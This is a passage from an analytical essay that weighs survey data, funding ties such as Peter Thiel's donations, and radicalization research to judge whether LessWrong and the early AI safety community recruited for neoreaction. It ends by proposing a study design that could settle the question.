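In 2012 only 19 people called themselves "Moldbuggian" in a further free-response question, so some of the 30 reactionaries may not have been followers of Yarvin. In 2013 about a quarter of respondents skipped the question, and excluding them raises that year's share to 3.3%. The fall from 2013 to 2014 could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

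The respondents were also self-selected. Neoreactionaries may have avoided a survey run by Alexander, who had published a book-length rebuttal of their views, or they may have been keen to be counted; the results don't show which. The 2016 survey drew 3,083 people, but its organisers also sought out readers who had moved to other sites. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* examines which opinions went with which political affiliation in that wider group, so its results can't safely be compared directly with those from 2014. Later surveys were much smaller, with 61 respondents in 2020 and 558 in 2023.

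Counting only people who call themselves neoreactionaries can also miss those who share some of the movement's beliefs. In 2014 respondents rated their agreement with "human biodiversity" from 1 to 5. The average was 2.9, just below the midpoint, but at least a quarter of those who answered gave it a 4 or a 5. That is more than 300 people, over ten times the number who called themselves neoreactionaries. Some of them may have taken the phrase to mean something milder than Sailer did. Still, the 1.9% alone does not show that neoreactionary ideas had no audience on LessWrong.

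A survey of LessWrong is at best a rough guide to who was in AI safety, because not all of the forum's readers were worried about AI and few worked in it. When readers were asked in 2014 which disaster was most likely to wipe out most of humanity, 16% chose unfriendly AI and 21% chose an engineered pandemic. They were broadly sympathetic to MIRI's mission, with an average agreement of 3.9 out of 5, but 2.8% of them worked in AI as academics or programmers.

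### From a share of readers to a share of neoreactionaries

The surveys measure the share of LessWrong readers who were neoreactionaries, while the recruitment claim is about the share of neoreactionaries who came through LessWrong. If LessWrong had far more readers than there were neoreactionaries, the first share could be tiny even if the second was large.

The share of neoreactionaries who read LessWrong is the number of LessWrong readers multiplied by the neoreactionary share of those readers, then divided by the number of neoreactionaries in the world. In the 2014 survey, 29 respondents chose the neoreactionary label. If the survey reached one reader in five and the other readers had similar politics, about 145 neoreactionaries read the forum. Nobody has counted neoreactionaries, so the totals below are guesses.

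| Neoreactionaries in the world | Share of them who read LessWrong |
|---|---|
| 200 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 7% |
| 20,000 | 0.7% |

The same survey result is consistent with all three rows, from the first, where LessWrong was close to being neoreaction's home, to the last, where it hardly mattered to the movement.

Even the first row wouldn't establish recruitment, because people can read a forum without being converted by it. If two-thirds of the 145 had read Yarvin before they saw LessWrong, the forum could have converted at most 48 people, or 24% of a movement of 200.

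Whichever row is right, the surveys show some link between LessWrong's readership and neoreaction. If there were 20,000 neoreactionaries among, say, 250 million English-speaking adults online, they made up 0.008% of that population, and LessWrong readers were about 240 times as likely as the average person to be neoreactionaries. With fewer neoreactionaries, the ratio would be higher. But 87% of the 2014 respondents were male, their average age was 28, and nearly a third worked with computers outside universities. The LessWrong surveys can't rule out that programmers' forums with no interest in AI had just as many neoreactionaries.

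### Readers of Slate Star Codex

Alexander's blog is the other place where the two groups met. Its questionnaire, *SSC Survey* (2014), asked, "Do you identify as a neoreactionary?" It asked separately whether people identified as LessWrong users, transhumanists, effective altruists or feminists, so a respondent could claim several identities at once. On LessWrong's survey, people had to pick the one political label that suited them best. A libertarian sympathetic to Yarvin might answer yes on Alexander's survey and "libertarian" on LessWrong's, so the shares of neoreactionaries in the two surveys aren't comparable.

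People could also skip the questionnaire if they had already taken that year's LessWrong survey and marked there that they read the blog. The results therefore left out many people who belonged to both communities, and measuring the overlap would require combining the answers from both surveys.

*SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) reports that about 5,500 Slate Star Codex readers answered the blog's survey. On a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), they placed themselves at 4.55 on average, and 32% put themselves right of centre. Alexander gave much the same survey to a hundred people on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay, and they averaged 4.5. His readers were therefore about as left-wing on average as an ordinary sample of internet users, but the average doesn't show how many were on the far right.

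Readers who commented more were further right. Those who never commented averaged 4.5, while those who commented many times a week averaged 6.3. Only 45 people, fewer than 1% of respondents, commented that often. But a visitor who judged the blog by its comments would have encountered those 45 far more often than the thousands of silent readers, which may be why journalists and survey-takers have described the same community so differently.

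One result is weak evidence about recruitment. People who had read the blog for more than two years averaged about 4.7, and those who had read it for less than one averaged 4.3. This could mean reading the blog moved people to the right. Alexander guessed instead that he had gained some conservative readers when he was writing more about the far right. A single survey can't separate the two explanations, because it doesn't record what long-time readers believed when they started reading.

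Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, still runs the survey. The 2025 edition drew 5,975 responses, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* includes public data for about 5,500 of them. The data describe today's readers, not those of 2010, and many of the people who mattered to early neoreaction had left rationalist sites long before the 2025 survey.

### Converts, or people who found each other

People who used LessWrong remember neoreactionaries there, but they disagree about how the forum affected them. In the thread under Miller's post, the user Zack M. Davis accepted that Yarvin and LessWrong shared far more readers than two randomly chosen blogs would. He thought both had attracted the same "type of contrarian nerd", and denied that LessWrong had caused anything. Another user, Vaniver, knew neoreactionaries who had met on the forum and then set up blogs. Vaniver also thought that learning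 to distrust one's biases had probably pushed some people toward the alt-right, though this wasn't the usual result.

Vaniver's account suggests a third possibility besides conversion and coincidence. LessWrong may have helped neoreaction to organise by introducing people who already half agreed with it, without changing anybody's mind. Once isolated admirers of Yarvin knew each other, they could start a group blog, as the founders of More Right did. This fits the forum's rules, which discouraged political argument and so made it hard to convert people there, but did not stop like-minded readers from meeting.

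The best first-hand evidence should be in *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?*, a LessWrong thread with 621 comments. One respondent, who grew up in Massachusetts, says that disgust with the Democrats there first made him a conservative, and that he would probably have gone the other way in a Republican town. His move to the right, at least, began before LessWrong. But people's accounts of their own conversions are unreliable. Neoreactionaries like to believe that they reasoned their way to their views, so they have some motive to credit a forum devoted to reasoning, while embarrassed rationalists have some motive to deny its influence.

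Departures also distort the surveys. Users in *NRx vs Prog Assumptions* recall several active neoreactionaries who decided LessWrong wasn't for them and later turned up at More Right. According to *Neoreactionary movement*, others left for Alexander's comment section after Yudkowsky repudiated them. Anyone who became a neoreactionary on LessWrong in 2011 and left in 2013 is missing from the 2014 figures. A survey would therefore show much the same result for a forum that converted people and then drove them away as for one that never converted anyone.

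Critics tend to argue for an overlap by naming people who belong to both groups. *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, published on Sandifer's site Eruditorum Press, says the two groups intersect "somewhat heavily" and gives Anissimov and the blogger nydwracu as examples. The piece acknowledges that it uses an odd definition of a rationalist, which covers people who have written about Yudkowsky. That would include Sandifer, who has written a good part of a book about him. The larger problem is that a list of names doesn't include the size of the groups, which is needed to judge the overlap because two people out of twenty is a much larger share than two out of two thousand.

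Anissimov is the only neoreactionary whom critics regularly name among MIRI's former employees. His is a single case, but it is stronger evidence of overlap than that of an ordinary forum user, because he held a senior post at a very small organisation.

### Thiel's money

The financial link is Peter Thiel. In 2006 he offered to match up to $100,000 in donations to the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, and he kept giving afterward. MIRI lists his foundation among its largest contributors, with about $1.6 million in total. This was a lot of money for a small non-profit whose ideas most academics ignored, and the institute might have done much less without it.

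Yarvin's money came later, as investment. In 2013 he co-founded a company, Tlon, to develop Urbit, a system meant to let people run personal servers. Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, and Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, together invested $1.1 million in return for shares, which could make them a profit. A gift to MIRI brought Thiel no shares, so it is better evidence of what he believed.

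There is better evidence that Thiel was drawn to Yarvin's politics. In a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." In emails that BuzzFeed published in 2017, Yarvin claimed to have watched the 2016 election at Thiel's house and called him "fully enlightened", though Yarvin had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

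Peter Thiel gave money to the founders of AI safety and invested in the founder of neoreaction, and had some sympathy with both. How much this shows about the two movements depends on what else he paid for. He put $500,000 into Facebook in 2004, pledged $3.5 million to research on ageing in 2006, and gave $500,000 in 2008 to a group that wanted to build independent cities at sea. He also spent about $2.6 million on Ron Paul's 2012 presidential campaign and about $10 million on lawsuits against the gossip site Gawker.

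Someone who backs *n* projects creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of projects with a common backer. Backing 50 projects, a low figure for an investor like Thiel, creates 1,225 pairs. In most of them, the two projects are otherwise unrelated. MIRI and Urbit are both more eccentric than Facebook, so this pair is less surprising than most, but they mainly share a backer who likes ambitious ideas that respectable people dismiss.

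Thiel's share of AI safety's funding has also shrunk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $14 million to MIRI and hundreds of millions to AI safety as a whole. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Donald Trump. If sharing a donor linked two movements, AI safety today would be linked more closely to the Democratic Party than to Yarvin.

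### The donors change sides

Thiel later turned against the people he had funded. At a dinner in November 2023, he warned Sam Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people" at OpenAI to believe in the dangers of AI, according to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025). In the autumn of 2025, Thiel gave four private lectures about the Antichrist in San Francisco. According to press reports based on recordings, he said the Antichrist of this century would be a luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

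Thiel based the insult in his lectures on an argument that people frightened by talk of the end of the world will accept a global government that promises them safety, and that such a government would be a tyranny nobody could escape. His objection has a real target in Bostrom's paper on intrusive policing and global government, published six years earlier. Neoreactionaries who want many small competing states would share the objection, as would many liberals.

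In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists "existential risk" among the names for a long campaign to demoralise society. It ends with a list that honours more than fifty "patron saints", including Land, neoreaction's best-known opponent of alignment, but not Yarvin. The list also includes the liberal economist Brad DeLong, Bertrand Russell, Andy Warhol and Kurzweil, so inclusion doesn't imply much agreement.

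Senior White House figures expressed similar hostility in 2025. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Vance once worked for Thiel, who gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. Vance has also mentioned Yarvin approvingly in an interview. According to *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026), David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI adviser, counted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the "doomers" and "committed leftists".

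Sacks's remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because he might have disliked Amodei for his politics even if they had agreed about AI. Amodei had given money to liberal causes and publicly criticised Trump. The column also calls the sorting of AI debates into left and right "inapt", and notes that the leading companies are all racing to build much the same thing.

Still, Thiel's change of position limits what his donations can prove, because critics who treat them as a sign of kinship also have to treat his later attacks as a sign of distance. By the mid-2020s, several of the people with the clearest ties to Yarvin or Land were using "AI safety" as an insult. But Thiel's early support remains part of how AI safety began, even though he is now one of its opponents.

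### What overlap studies have measured

No published study seems to measure how far the readers, links or citations of AI safety and neoreaction overlapped. The nearest thing is a map of neoreactionary websites, drawn by a blogger in the movement in the early 2010s, that included LessWrong. Readers on LessWrong were puzzled by the inclusion. The map shows which sites its maker thought belonged together and doesn't count the links between them.

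Researchers have done this kind of work on other communities. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 72 million comments from 349 channels, which they sorted into the alt-right, two milder groups and a comparison group of mainstream media. They followed individual accounts over time and found that many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented only on the milder ones. They started with the people in the extreme group and looked at where they had come from, which is the direction that matters for recruitment.

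Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (2021). They used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans, which show what people watched even if they never commented. Much of the traffic to far-right videos came from outside YouTube, from people who already viewed such material elsewhere on the web. The two studies addressed different questions and don't strictly contradict each other. Together they show why a trail from one site to another isn't enough to establish that the first site changed the person, who may have been looking for the second site all along.

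### A study that could decide

Most of the records needed for a better test of whether LessWrong commenters later adopted neoreactionary views still exist. Comments on LessWrong, Overcoming Bias, Yarvin's blog and Slate Star Codex carry names and dates, and many people used the same pseudonym on every site. Researchers could start with everyone who first commented on LessWrong between 2009 and 2012 and had no earlier activity on a neoreactionary site, then record whether each person defended neoreactionary views over the next perhaps four years. Commenting on Yarvin's blog shouldn't count as defending those views, because Hanson commented there without becoming a neoreactionary.

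The study would need a comparison group, and the meaning of the result would depend largely on which group was chosen. Comparing LessWrong's readers with those of a gardening forum would make LessWrong look bad. Better candidates are readers of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution, both of which also sent readers to LessWrong. Researchers would match people by age, job and earlier politics where that information was available. A large group of libertarians would be especially useful, since Yarvin started out as a libertarian.

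| Finding | What it would support |
|---|---|
| LessWrong users became neoreactionaries more often than similar people elsewhere | Recruitment |
| The rates were about the same | Both sites attracted the same kind of person |
| Most neoreactionaries on LessWrong had commented on Yarvin's blog first | Neoreactionaries coming to LessWrong, not leaving it as converts |
| The rates were the same, but LessWrong's neoreactionaries started more blogs together | A meeting place |

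LessWrong may have had too few regular commenters for this comparison. By late 2012, about 1,390 people had written at least ten comments there. Researchers would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a difference between a conversion rate of 3% on LessWrong and 1% elsewhere. To tell 2% from 1%, they would need about 2,300 in each group, more than the number of regular commenters. They could therefore miss a doubling of the rate unless they included people who commented only once or twice, whose politics would be harder to establish.

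Silent readers, who made up about a third of respondents to the 2014 survey, would leave no trace. Researchers could reach some of them by interviewing neoreactionaries and asking for dated evidence of what they read first, such as old emails or browser bookmarks.

The same researchers could also test the claim that neoreaction and AI safety shared a community. They could record every link and citation between the two sets of writers, with its date and whether it was friendly. They should separate AI safety researchers from LessWrong users who never worked on AI. If the friendly links came almost entirely from those LessWrong users, neoreaction would have shared a community with LessWrong but hardly with AI safety.

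Researchers could start a smaller test now, using the public data from the 2017 Slate Star Codex survey. It covers 5,048 people, who were asked about their political philosophy, how long they had read the blog and how they had found it. Alexander's guess about his older readers would look right if most of the neoreactionary respondents had arrived through neoreactionary sites. If most had come from LessWrong instead, there would be good reason to fund the larger study.
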